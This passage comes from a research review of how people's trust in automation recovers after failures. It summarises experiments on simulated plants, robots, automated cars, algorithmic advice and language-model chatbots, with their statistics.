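Experience seems to speed recovery. In a second experiment by Abe and colleagues, the trust of operators with little experience fluctuated after successive malfunctions and stabilised only gradually, while highly experienced operators recovered their trust rapidly. Raeth and Reising had predicted nearly the reverse for pilots. They assumed that experienced pilots would average over a longer history, and so would lose less trust at each failure but take longer to regain it. In their simulation of a combat mission with seven failures, the experienced pilot's calculated trust reached 90% about 17 minutes later than the inexperienced pilot's. Abe and colleagues' result is evidence against this prediction, at least for industrial operators. A long memory would slow recovery if people used it only to average their experiences,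 but experienced operators can also use it to recognise when normal running resumes.

### Robots that fail without making amends

Operators can rate their trust at the end of each plant trial, but a moving robot offers no such natural pause. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues asked people supervising a robot to report changes in their trust during the run. The robot's reliability dropped at different times for different people. Trust showed inertia, as it had in the plant, and ratings at the end of the run didn't reflect the trust lost after early drops in reliability. This is consistent with trust having partly recovered by then, although people may also give more weight to recent events.

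A project report on the research behind this experiment, on the grants database Grantome, adds that status feedback increased operators' trust in the robot but also gave them more work. It also says that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. A rise in trust after a failure could therefore come from an operator paying less attention, which would not be a desirable way for trust to recover.

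In a firefighting game run by Webb and colleagues, players answered a single question about their trust in a robot nine times: four times before it refused to help, once just after, and four times later. Players who got no explanation for the refusal regained about half of the trust they had lost, and their ninth rating was still statistically significantly lower than their fourth. Because the robot went back to helping and made no further attempt to explain itself, this is one of the better estimates of partial recovery without repair.

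The same players' scores on a longer questionnaire fell from 70.59 to 64.24. This fall is weak evidence about recovery, because they filled in the first questionnaire before they had trained or played with the robot. Scores fell almost as far in the group that got an explanation, even though that group's ratings during the game had returned nearly to their level before the refusal. But on individual questions, ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team fell among players who got no explanation and rose among those who got one. A robot that resumes work shows that it can help, but people may still see its earlier refusal as unwillingness.

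When failures repeat, the timing of trust ratings can hide recovery. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after a failure-free first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. It did not fall significantly further after the second and third failures. But participants gave no ratings after the two failure-free puzzles in between, so their trust may have recovered each time and then fallen again, or it may have stayed near 5.7 throughout.

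Repeating the same failure appeared to do less harm than mixing different ones, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure. Acknowledging a failure made a significant difference to trust when the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, but not after a 15-second freeze. An apology may have added little in that case because the freeze ended by itself and left the participant nothing to fix.

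Sometimes trust rises even while the errors continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes an experiment with a robot that helped bathe people. Ratings of its reliability, technical competence and understandability fell when it began to make mistakes, then rose almost to their starting level as the mistakes continued. The first and last ratings did not differ significantly. Participants may have come to see the mistakes as harmless after nothing bad came of them.

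Tabatabaei and colleagues cite similar cases from longer periods of use. People who met a small humanoid robot over several sessions reported growing trust although its error rate stayed constant. Professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements, and logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system in a similar way, correcting its suggestions where necessary. Kelly and colleagues note that air traffic controllers came to accept and rely on software that warns them when two aircraft may come too close, despite its known reliability problems, because they understood its limits and saw its benefit. In these cases users became better at working with a machine that had not itself improved.

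## Driver trust after automated driving failures

In some driving experiments, trust recovers more slowly after a failure than it does in simulated plants, and it levels off below where it started. In others, drivers regain all the trust they lost within minutes. Slower recovery would make sense in cars because a faulty pump in a simulated plant spoils some milk, while a faulty car can kill its driver, who may have only a few seconds to notice the problem and take over.

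### Two simulator experiments with different results

Trust recovered fastest in the simulator experiment with 31 drivers at Ulm University, described earlier. The car drove itself along a 23-mile motorway route while the drivers played Tetris on a tablet. Each time it overtook another vehicle, the researchers paused the simulation and asked the drivers about their trust. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the drivers. The car slowed down, pulled over and stopped safely, and these drivers drove manually for a short time.

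Drivers' trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a 7-point scale after the malfunction. It rose to 5.74 at the next rating, slightly above its level before the malfunction, and to 5.99 two ratings later.

| Group | Just before | Just after | Next rating | Two ratings later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| No malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Difference | +0.36 | −0.16 | +0.25 | +0.27 |

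The recovery looks a little less complete when compared with the group that had no malfunction. That group's trust also dipped halfway through and then rose. The researchers suspected that the halfway questionnaire may have made people more critical, because it was longer and also covered matters such as the car's competence. If so, part of the rise after the malfunction came from returning to the shorter version. Based on the difference between the groups, the malfunction lowered trust by 0.52 points. Drivers had regained 79% of that by the next rating and 83% two ratings later. With only 15 or 16 people in each group, the remaining shortfall could easily be due to chance.

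Mishler (2019) found a slower recovery in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, a thesis reporting the results of the seven-drive design described earlier. The 122 participants, all students, supervised the car with their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals. In the fourth drive, the car met a construction site in its lane. It steered around the site for 38 students and issued a takeover request to another 42 about six seconds before it would have reached the site. For the other 42, it gave no warning and kept going. Of these, 26 crashed, compared with only one of the students who received a takeover request.

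Trust had risen over the first three drives. After the hazard, it fell in both groups whose car had failed to handle it. Trust began to recover in the fifth drive but then levelled off. By the end, it had returned to about its level after the practice session, but not to its level just before the hazard. Mishler tested the recovery of the two groups together, so the result combines students who got a warning with students who did not.

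The most obvious difference between the experiments is how the failures ended. Drivers in Ulm learned that the car could stop itself safely when something went wrong, while students who crashed learned that it could miss an obstacle completely. But the crashes can't explain everything, because nearly all the students who got a takeover request avoided the site, and their trust afterwards was not significantly higher than that of the students who got no warning. An equivalence test also failed to show that the two groups' trust was the same, so the crashes may still have lowered trust somewhat further.

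The Ulm drivers had all experienced the same malfunction and safe stop in practice before the main drive, which might also have helped them recover. But a second experiment at Ulm, with 47 people, suggests that practice was not the main reason they recovered so fast. Eleven of the drivers who experienced a malfunction in this experiment had never seen one in practice and knew only that the car had a safe mode. Their trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, returned to 5.55 at the next rating and reached 5.96 by the end of the drive. Another 12 drivers had practised the safe stop and learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. Their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67. In these small groups, preparation seems to have prevented most of the loss of trust, but drivers recovered quickly without it.

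A lack of time doesn't explain the slow recovery either, because the students in Mishler's study had at least 15 minutes of faultless driving after the hazard. The question they answered may matter more. Mishler told them to rate the system as a whole across all their drives, which would slow the recovery in their ratings even if they had fully accepted that the car was working again.

Suppose a student's trust is the average of her experience over all her drives. The bad drive, her fourth, makes up a quarter of that experience when it happens and a seventh after the seventh drive, so by then she has regained only 43% of the trust she lost. She would need 36 faultless drives after the bad one to regain 90%. If Mishler had asked how much she trusted the car at that moment, she might have given a much higher rating.

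The levelling off is also ambiguous. Trust also stopped rising among the students whose car made no errors, perhaps because their attention wandered or they disliked how the car drove, so the plateau may have had little to do with the hazard. But over the last four drives, trust was significantly lower in the two groups whose car had failed to handle the hazard than in the group without an error, and that difference is harder to attribute to something other than the failure.

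Students whose car had missed the construction site also rated the fifth, sixth and seventh drives as more difficult than did students whose car had made no error, although the drives were identical. Mishler suggests that the high rating they gave the fourth drive anchored their later ratings. They may also have watched the road more closely from then on, which would make an easy drive feel harder.

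### Takeover requests

A takeover request usually lowers drivers' trust, though often only briefly, even though it shows that the car can detect its own limits.

Everyone in the first Ulm experiment received a takeover request before the halfway point. Average trust across both groups fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52 by the next rating. After a second request at the end of the drive, trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47 and did not recover. It had dropped further, to 5.27, by the final rating, even though the automation had taken over again by then. Drivers who had experienced the malfunction showed the same steady decline as those who had not.

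Perhaps the repeated request made drivers see the limit as a regular nuisance. But the final rating also used the longer questionnaire, which had coincided with a dip halfway through the drive. No ratings followed, and it is quite possible that trust would have returned after a few more minutes.

The results of other experiments on takeover requests appear to conflict, possibly because trust was measured at different times. Mishler describes a 2015 experiment by Hergeth and colleagues in which trust dropped slightly right after a request and then recovered. Two other teams, led by Gold and by Körber, gave drivers three requests each and found no loss of trust. But they measured trust only before and after the whole drive, so it could have fallen and recovered several times in between.

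*Developing human-machine trust* (Abe, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that trust fell temporarily after a failure and returned during a faultless drive. Jieun Lee's thesis describes the experiment in more detail. The 56 drivers, aged 19 to 75, supervised a partially automated car in four simulated drives. In the third drive, either sudden fog or a malfunction caused the automation to switch off on a bend. In both cases it notified the driver five seconds beforehand, so even the malfunction was much like a takeover request.

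On average, trust fell by 3.6 points out of 100 after the failure and rose by 6.2 points in the next drive. Although the rise was larger than the fall, the fall was not statistically significant, so there was little lost trust to recover. The study also had no group that drove without a failure, so some of the rise may have been ordinary growth in trust.

Of the 56 drivers, 36 lost trust after the failure, and 32 of these regained at least some of it in the next drive. The other 20 trusted the car more after it had failed, possibly because they had seen that it would warn them and that they could take over. On a separate yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the car, 47 drivers said yes before the failure, 43 after it and 46 at the end.

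### Failures in the first minutes of use

In the experiments so far, the car worked well for a while before it failed. A driver whose car fails almost immediately has seen little good performance to weigh against the failure.

Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, varied when the failure occurred. Their 61 drivers spent 35 minutes on a simulated motorway in a highly automated car and were free to do as they liked. The lane markings disappeared once, for 350 metres, and the car zigzagged, straying up to 1.2 metres sideways. This happened one minute into the drive for 30 people and near the end for the other 31. Between those two points, the car dealt correctly with roadworks, a slow truck and a deer crossing the road.

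Drivers who had seen the car zigzag at the start reported that their trust had risen by the next rating, six minutes later. Their trust then stopped rising, although the car handled all three later situations well. The other drivers' trust grew as they watched the car handle these situations.

The drivers also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the experiment. The published group averages, when combined, show that trust rose from about 59 to 70 points out of 100 among drivers who experienced the early failure, and from about 60 to 79 among those who experienced the late one. The late group trusted the car more even though they had seen it zigzag only minutes before. First impressions seem to have mattered more than how recent the failure was.

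There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the car had coloured lights that showed whether it had detected a problem, and for about half of the drivers the lights were sometimes wrong. In a statistical model of the ratings during the drive, drivers who had the late failure gave ratings 7.65 points higher, but only if their lights were accurate. Second, Manchon and colleagues did not measure recovery from the late failure, because the drive ended soon afterwards with an unplanned takeover request. That request lowered trust by 20 to 26 points, about as much as the zigzagging did.

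Many of the drivers never worked out why the car had zigzagged. When the researchers explained it afterwards, people were surprised that the car needed lane markings to find its way. Without knowing this, they could not tell that roadworks, a truck and a deer were poor tests of whether the fault would return.

A series of trials at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover suggests that people can regain trust after an early failure if they take enough trips. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how each person took nine trips of about four minutes, alone in a real driverless pod that travelled at no more than six miles an hour. On one trip the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away and lost all power. The wall was a fabric sheet with empty space behind it.

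Twenty-five people experienced the incident on their fifth trip. Their trust dropped sharply but recovered at once, and by the seventh trip it was higher than just before the incident. Another 25 experienced it on their first trip. Their trust fell by about the same amount but rose only slowly, taking around seven trips to return to its level before the trial. By the ninth trip, the two groups reported the same level of trust.

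The evidence-counting model described earlier, in which trust is the share of a person's evidence that is favourable, predicts that the groups will end with the same level of trust, because trust depends on the number of good and bad experiences, not their order. Someone who starts with a weight of 2 for good evidence and 1 for bad, and then has eight good trips and one bad one, ends with trust of 10/12, or 0.83, whichever trip went wrong.

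But the model is wrong about how trust changes along the way. It predicts that a failure lowers trust less after four good trips than on the first trip, and that trust takes more good trips to recover if it was high before the failure. In the pod, the drops were about equal, and trust recovered much faster after the later failure. Proctor's explanation is that people who had already seen the pod work well took the incident for a momentary glitch, while people who experienced it on their first trip had no such reason to dismiss it.

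The pod trials were small, and Proctor presents them as pilot work that needs repeating with larger samples. The two groups took part in separate trials, so they may have differed in other ways. Neither trial included people who took the same nine trips without an incident. The pod was also slow, so probably few riders feared for their lives.

Still, the trials may help explain why Manchon's drivers did not catch up. In another trial, 20 people took eight four-minute trips and 20 took four eight-minute trips. Both groups spent 32 minutes in the pod, but those who took more trips reported higher trust throughout. If completing trips builds trust better than spending time in the vehicle, a single 35-minute drive may have given drivers too little opportunity to recover from a bad start.

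### Experiments that measure only the loss

Drivers in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them, which may make it easier to trust the car again after a failure. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *When the automated driving system fails*, avoided this problem by driving 261 people around a test track as passengers in a real Level 3 car. Almost half of them witnessed a malfunction. The malfunction reduced their trust, their liking for automated cars and their intention to use one, and it made the cars seem less useful and harder to use.

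This is some of the best evidence that a failure in a real car lowers trust. The sample is more than eight times as large as in the first Ulm experiment, and the passengers were actually moving. But Xu and colleagues compared people who had just seen a malfunction with people who had not, which cannot show how long the loss of trust lasts. They would have needed to take the same people on further rides without a fault and ask them again. The results also come from passengers, who do not have the reassurance of having taken over successfully.

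Silent failures, in which the car gives no warning, raise the same difficulty. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, studied a simulated Level 3 car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. They analysed results from 50 people, who each took four drives of about five minutes. The fault occurred in every drive. In two drives, a warning appeared when the gap became too short, and in the other two the driver had to notice the problem unaided.

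Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. Heavy traffic also lowered trust, but by less than the lack of a warning did. Before the session, 74% of the participants agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28% did. The share who thought automation offered more safety than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%.

Every test drive included a fault, so these people had no chance to regain trust by seeing the car perform well. The ratings weakly suggest that a silent failure did not fix their opinion permanently. Correa-Jullian and colleagues varied the order of the drives, so many people had a drive with a warning after one without. If the silent failure had kept their trust low, the ratings after the two kinds of drive would have been closer together. But people can be less upset by a fault that comes with a warning and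 still be far from trusting the car again.

### Days, weeks and months of driving

A car owner's trust in her car may change between drives, for example while it is parked overnight.

In two simulator studies at the Technical University of Munich, 45 people took five 25-minute city drives, one or two days apart. The car was partially automated, so drivers had to keep watching the road. For 22 people, the automation worked without a fault until the last drive. The other 23 received five takeover requests in every drive, each with four seconds' notice.

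In both groups, trust tended to rise a little during a drive and drop a little before the next one. Among people whose car never failed, the drops became smaller with experience. An experiment that ends on the day of the failure would miss these drops and might overstate how much of a recovery lasts until the next trip.

Drivers who kept receiving takeover requests trusted the car less than the others did, but the requests did not lower their trust further from one drive to the next. Unlike drivers who experience only one failure, they kept getting new evidence of the car's limits. Their lower trust was therefore a response to how the car still behaved, and there is little reason to expect it to recover fully.

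Experience with takeover requests also seems to have made drivers safer. Near the end of the fifth and last drive, the car ignored a speed limit sign and a construction barrier without warning. The drivers who were used to takeover requests reacted faster, and one of the 23 collided with an obstacle, compared with two of the 22 others. Trust fell after this failure in both groups, though apparently less among those who were used to requests. The two groups came from studies run several months apart, and drivers were not randomly assigned to them, so differences between the samples may explain part of these results. Because the failure came in the last drive, the studies don't show whether trust later recovered.

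The Munich researchers also describe a 2019 study by Large and colleagues, in which 49 people used a more highly automated car on five consecutive days. Trust increased with repeated use, even after an emergency handover. The drivers had ten seconds to take over, which may have made the handover less alarming than the four-second requests in Munich.

Most evidence from real roads concerns growing familiarity rather than recovery. The 15 drivers described earlier, who used adaptive cruise control for two months, came to trust it quickly, and their trust then changed little. In four-week field trials by Reagan and colleagues, drivers using partial automation became more likely to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel as the weeks passed. They had probably encountered some of the system's limits, so encountering a limit apparently does not stop people from relaxing. But the trials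 did not track what each driver did after a particular incident, and hand position is an uncertain sign of trust.

In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that drivers' trust rose during simulator sessions with takeover requests. Four months later it had dropped, but it was still higher than before the experiment. Assuming most of the drivers had not used a similar car in the meantime, trust can evidently fade without any failure. Distrust might fade in the same way, which would help drivers recover from a bad experience even if they never used the car again. The study could not test this, because its drivers experienced takeovers but not failures.

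Like the players in the firefighting game, the people in these experiments had little opportunity or reason to stop using the automation. The Munich researchers asked people to keep it on as much as possible, and none of the 56 drivers in Jieun Lee's experiment tried to switch it off. A car owner frightened by a failure may drive by hand from then on and miss the good trips that restored trust in the simulators, a problem known as the hot stove effect. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to record incidents and later use of the feature in the same cars over several months. None of these experiments did so, so their recovery rates apply only to people who keep using the automation.

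## Use of advice after an algorithm or AI system errs

A driver usually has to choose between leaving the automation on and switching it off, but someone who receives a forecast or a diagnosis from an algorithm can adopt it, ignore it or move part of the way towards it. Even if she ignores it, she may find out later whether it was right. Being able to follow advice partially and to check advice she ignored could both help trust recover after an error. But research on this kind of advice grew rapidly with evidence that people abandon algorithms too readily.

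### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do, and were shown the actual outcomes. Others did not see the model's forecasts. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's, often their own, would determine their pay in the next stage. People who had seen the model err chose it less often, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

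This experiment is good evidence that seeing errors reduces use, but it does not show whether use recovers, because participants chose only once. It would record the same choice for a person who rejected the model but would have returned to it after three good forecasts as for one who would never have returned.

Some researchers now use "algorithm aversion" more broadly. *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, 2022) defines it as the irrational discounting of advice that is superior but imperfect, whether or not the person has seen the algorithm fail. If someone who avoided an algorithm from the start comes to use it more, that increase is not recovery from a failure.

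*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reviews several reasons to expect distrust of an algorithm to last. People may expect an algorithm to be perfect because they see it as a mechanical process with no room for chance, so its errors stick in their memory. They also tend to believe that algorithms, unlike people, can't adapt, which suggests that an algorithm that has failed once will always fail in similar situations. But people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and recent events are the easiest to recall, so a run of good advice might outweigh an old error.

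### One bad flood forecast

Leffrang and colleagues tested recovery over ten decisions. Participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation, deciding how high to stack sandbags beside a river. For each decision, they looked at the water levels of the past few days and forecast the next turning point in centimetres. They then saw an adviser's forecast and the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods, and could revise their own forecast before learning the actual level. They lost 50 tokens for every centimetre of error in either direction, and their bonus depended on how many tokens they had left at the end.

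Leffrang and colleagues gave participants identical numerical advice, which some believed came from an algorithm and others believed came from a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first of ten rounds, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good. They analysed the results of 87 of the 100 participants, 42 with the algorithm and 45 with the expert.

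They measured use by the weight of advice, ignoring the direction in which people moved. If a manager first forecasts 300 cm, receives advice of 340 cm and moves away from it to 290 cm, their version gives a weight of 0.25, the same as if she had moved towards it to 310 cm. The measure also becomes unstable when the first forecast is close to the advice. With the same advice, the weight is 3 if she starts at 338 cm and ends at 344 cm, and undefined if she starts at exactly 340 cm. Partly for this reason, one of the two main comparisons included only 84 of the 87 participants, and the other only 76.

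The first comparison covered the change from round 1 to round 2, right after people learned of the error. The weight of the algorithm's advice and the weight of the expert's changed by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.007. But the standard error was 0.137, so the results are compatible with a difference of about 0.27 in either direction, which would be large compared with the average weight of 0.36. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the error reduced people's use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's.

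The second comparison covered the change from round 2 to round 10. The algorithm's advice gained 0.28 more weight than the expert's, or 0.32 more after adjusting for how useful people had expected the advice to be. Only the adjusted difference was significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.62. So the algorithm's advice probably did gain more weight than the expert's, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

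Leffrang and colleagues had predicted this faster gain because they thought people expect more from algorithms and would return to that view once the error looked like an outlier. But participants expected about the same from both advisers before the first round. As an alternative explanation, the researchers suggest that people began with some doubts about the algorithm and lost them as it performed well.

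It is hard to say whether any of this is recovery, because the error came in the first round, before people had any experience with the adviser on which to base their trust. The weight they gave the advice in round 1, before learning it was wrong, reflects a first impression, and they may have discounted the bad forecast because it looked odd. No group received good advice in all ten rounds, so the later gain could be what happens when people discover a good adviser, with or without an early error.

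The display may also have reduced the effect of the one terrible forecast. It showed the adviser's average error over 34 periods, which gave people a reason to treat that forecast as an exception. Many users of real systems have no such reason.

### Repeated choices with feedback

Other experiments test whether people come to use an algorithm that keeps making errors. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 students faced 40 rounds in which they could either predict whether a share price would rise or fall or leave the prediction to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. The students knew this figure and answered test questions to check that they understood it. Each correct prediction paid 50 cents, so a student could expect €14 by always delegating and €10 by always guessing, which would be right about half the time.

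In the first five rounds, the students delegated 25.2% of their decisions. The share rose to 42% in rounds 6 to 10 and 46% in rounds 11 to 15, then levelled off at about half and was 51.1% in the last five rounds.

Most of this aversion can't have been a response to errors, since 72% of the students rejected the algorithm in the first round. Use of the algorithm roughly doubled even though an algorithm that is right 70% of the time gets about 12 predictions in 40 wrong. After every round the students saw how the price had moved, how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always delegating. The last figure in particular made it hard for them to keep believing in their own intuition.

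The students may therefore have lost confidence in themselves rather than gained trust in the algorithm. Filiz and colleagues suspect that algorithm aversion and overconfidence are closely related, and the experiment can't separate them. Either change would increase delegation under Lee and Moray's rule that operators use automation when they trust it more than themselves, so a recovery of use doesn't necessarily mean that trust has recovered.

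The plateau cost the students money. If they guessed whenever they didn't delegate, they would have been right about 60% of the time in the last five rounds and earned 30 cents a round, instead of the 35 they would have earned by always delegating. Only five of the 143 students consistently did the algorithm's calculations by hand, which would have matched its success rate but taken much more effort.

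Freisinger and colleagues used a better algorithm and could see how people responded to its individual errors. In each of seven rounds, their 474 participants bet on whether three crowdfunding projects would reach their funding goals. Each time, they could place the bets themselves or delegate the decision to the algorithm, an AI system that classified about 90% of projects correctly. Afterwards, everyone, including people who had not used the algorithm, learned how much they had won and how the algorithm would have done.

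One group got no special treatment. Another paid a small fee to use the algorithm, and a third received a small bonus for using it. The fourth group could make minor changes to its bets. The fifth learned that earlier participants who mostly used the algorithm had earned an average of €3.11, compared with €2.40 for those who mostly did not.

| Group | Delegated in rounds 1 and 2 | Delegated in rounds 6 and 7 |
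|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 50% | 67% |
| Fee for use | 33% | 51% |
| Bonus for use | 60% | 73% |
| Could adjust the bets | 58% | 74% |
| Told of others' success | 73% | 77% |

Delegation dipped in all five groups in round 4, after people had seen the algorithm make its first mistakes. It was later higher than at the start in every group, although the increase in the last group was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the mistakes did not put most people off for good. But the starting level was roughly the level before people had used the algorithm. Freisinger and colleagues did not test whether delegation returned to its level just before the dip, or to the level it would have reached without the mistakes.

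In their statistical model, someone with an otherwise even chance of delegating had a 39% chance if the algorithm had erred in the previous round. Each additional round raised the odds of delegating by about 31%, so the increase over two rounds more than offset the drop after one error.

In the same model, errors also had an indirect effect, because people who had delegated in the previous round had more than twice the odds of delegating again. An error that led someone to place her own bets in one round made her somewhat less likely to delegate in the next, even after the error's direct effect had passed. This resembles the inertia of operators in the simulated plants.

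### Early and late errors

Measuring recovery properly requires an error after a period of good advice. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving algorithmic advice. They compared early errors with late ones. Stated trust fell significantly after both and recovered quickly. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors do less damage and allow a quicker recovery, because people who have seen a system perform well tolerate an occasional mistake.

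*When Algorithms Err* also found that late errors reduced people's reliance on a predictive algorithm only temporarily. An early error reduced reliance substantially, by more than a late one did, and the effect persisted. Since early errors had only brief effects in another experiment, something other than timing must also matter.

One likely explanation is how much control people have over the advice. *When Algorithms Err* also reports that the timing of an error stopped making a significant difference when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Kahr's participants had a good deal of control, since they made their own judgement on every case and then decided how far to change it. Someone with that much control can give an algorithm a little weight while she sees how it performs. Someone who can only accept or reject its predictions may reject them all after a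 moderate loss of trust.

Timing seemed to matter in the driverless pod trials, where trust recovered much faster from a later incident than from one on the first trip. Riders had no control over the pod, so the slow recovery after an early incident also fits this explanation. However, this is only a comparison between very different experiments.

In the legal cases, trust could return to its earlier level and still be lower than it would have been without the model's errors. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, people estimated jail sentences for 20 criminal cases with the help of an AI model. When the model was accurate, their stated trust rose significantly over the sequence, while their reliance on it held steady. A return to the earlier level is therefore probably closer to a full recovery for reliance than for stated trust.

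### Recovery after a bad spell

Recovery is less complete when an AI system has been wrong most of the time for a while. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged whether a simulated AI had identified pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor, or shapes that the researchers had made up and given names such as "Scleratice". Participants could spot the AI's errors on familiar pictures, but without feedback they could do little more than guess on the rest.

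The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants read a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or said it had been updated. Another 60 people, 30 for each of the two kinds of picture, read no message, so their results are a direct test of unaided recovery.

Average trust across all groups fell from 3.94 to 3.20 on a 7-point scale for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals while the AI was performing badly. It then recovered only partly among people who got no message. Some of them said better answers had restored part of their trust, while others said their trust was gone. One wrote that the AI "has to re-earn my trust".

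Partial recovery is about what one would expect if people based their trust on the AI's cumulative accuracy. From the reported accuracies, this was 80% after the first phase, 50% after the second and 60% after the third. Someone whose trust tracked it would have regained a third of the trust lost in the second phase by the end of the third.

Among people who saw exactly the same answers, those who were told of an update ended with trust about 0.71 points higher than those who got no message. The gap appeared for both shapes and animals, and was roughly as large as the average loss of trust during the bad spell. A promise to do better worked no better than no message. An update gives people a reason to set aside the old errors, because they came from a different model. Without that reason, users can see that the answers have improved but can't tell whether the cause of the errors is gone.

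Participants in the experiment were also more likely to accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture, which they couldn't check, if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. The odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high for both shapes and animals. Recovery in one part of a task can therefore spread to another. Whether it should spread depends on whether the AI is about equally good at both parts, which participants couldn't tell from what they saw.

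Rittenberg and colleagues also varied reliability over time, using a colour-identification task. Ku placed a period of poor performance between two good ones. In Ku's thesis, fluid intelligence predicted recovery, but working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) did not.

The journal version of the study reaches a different conclusion about working memory. According to *lab news* from catlab, the Clemson University laboratory that ran the study, 111 people monitored an automated memory aid while doing arithmetic. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 65%, then returned to 100%. Both fluid intelligence and working memory predicted how much trust people recovered. People with better working memory were also less inclined to think of automation as either working perfectly or not at all, which may have helped them accept an aid that had failed for a time.

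The result for working memory evidently depends on how the researchers analyse the data, so it is best treated as unsettled. The result for fluid intelligence is the same in both versions. The article also reports that people lost about the same amount of trust whatever their abilities. If so, cognitive ability matters little when the aid fails and more during the recovery, when people have to notice that the aid has improved and revise their opinion of it.

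### Language models

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models can give wrong answers that are as convincing as right ones, a problem that earlier experiments mostly avoided. If people don't notice an error, it doesn't lower their trust, so there is no loss to recover from. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people a series of questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Some answers were correct, and others were wrong but came with explanations the researchers had designed to be persuasive. When people said they were judging by the explanation, they rated their trust at 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones.

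People noticed some of the wrong answers. Average trust in the next task was 4.2 after one sound explanation and above 5.8 after ten in a row. It was 4.1 after one detected wrong answer and close to 2 after ten in a row. At first sight, trust seems to recover steadily during good streaks and fall steadily during bad ones.

But these averages come from streaks of different lengths, and different people may have contributed to each. Fan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as detected if the participant rated their trust at 3 or below. People who rate everything low will therefore produce many of the long streaks of detected errors, and their next rating will probably also be low. Most of the tasks had wrong answers, so long runs of sound explanations must also have been fairly rare. The rise from 4.2 to 5.8 therefore doesn't establish how a typical user's trust changes after an error.

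A more direct analysis found that whether one answer was correct had almost no effect on trust in the next. Trust was 0.37 points higher when the current answer was correct, but whether the previous answer had been correct changed it by only 0.01 points. People seem to have judged each answer on its own. Trust did decline slowly over the whole session, from about 4.9 to 4.5, as one would expect if many small disappointments added up.

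The lack of carry-over could mean that people recover from a chatbot's error almost instantly. It could also mean that ratings of individual answers don't capture what people think of the chatbot as a whole, just as a reader may believe one article in a newspaper she generally distrusts. To tell which, researchers would have to let people discover one clear error after a run of good answers, then give the same people more good answers and ask what they think of both the answer and the chatbot.

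Researchers studying recovery would also need to keep the questions similarly difficult throughout. catlab describes another experiment, in which 398 undergraduates answered 30 quiz questions and chose each time whether to work alone, consult an AI chatbot or rely on an AI-generated answer. About half of the variation in their use of AI came from stable differences between students. The rest varied from question to question, and the students sought help mainly when they felt they did not know the topic. If a chatbot errs just before a run of easy questions, use will fall for reasons that have little to do with trust, and it will rise again when the questions get harder.

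### Conditions that go with recovery

None of these experiments varied the conditions for recovery one at a time, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing them. Isolated errors after good advice did the least lasting damage to trust, while trust came back only partly after ten mostly wrong answers. The experiments with simulated plants found the same contrast between scattered and consecutive malfunctions, with the overall failure rate held constant. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that trust is more likely to recover after a single error than after a run of them.

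The evidence that seeing outcomes helps trust recover is more indirect. People used the algorithm more over time, despite its repeated errors, when Filiz and Freisinger showed them how it had done in every round. People who never learn the outcome can regain trust only through the answers they can check, as with the familiar pictures. But they are also less likely to notice errors, so a user who can't check a chatbot's answers may lose little trust in the first place, even if losing more might be better for her.

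Recovery also seems to require that people keep receiving advice. In the flood experiment, a manager who gave the algorithm no weight still saw its next forecast and then the actual water level. Students who bet on their own intuition still learned what the algorithm would have earned them. These people could change their minds at no risk. Ordinary users who stop asking an AI system for advice seldom get this information. Users who learn only from the advice they follow cannot find out that it has become good if they have stopped following it.

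## When reported trust and actual use recover differently

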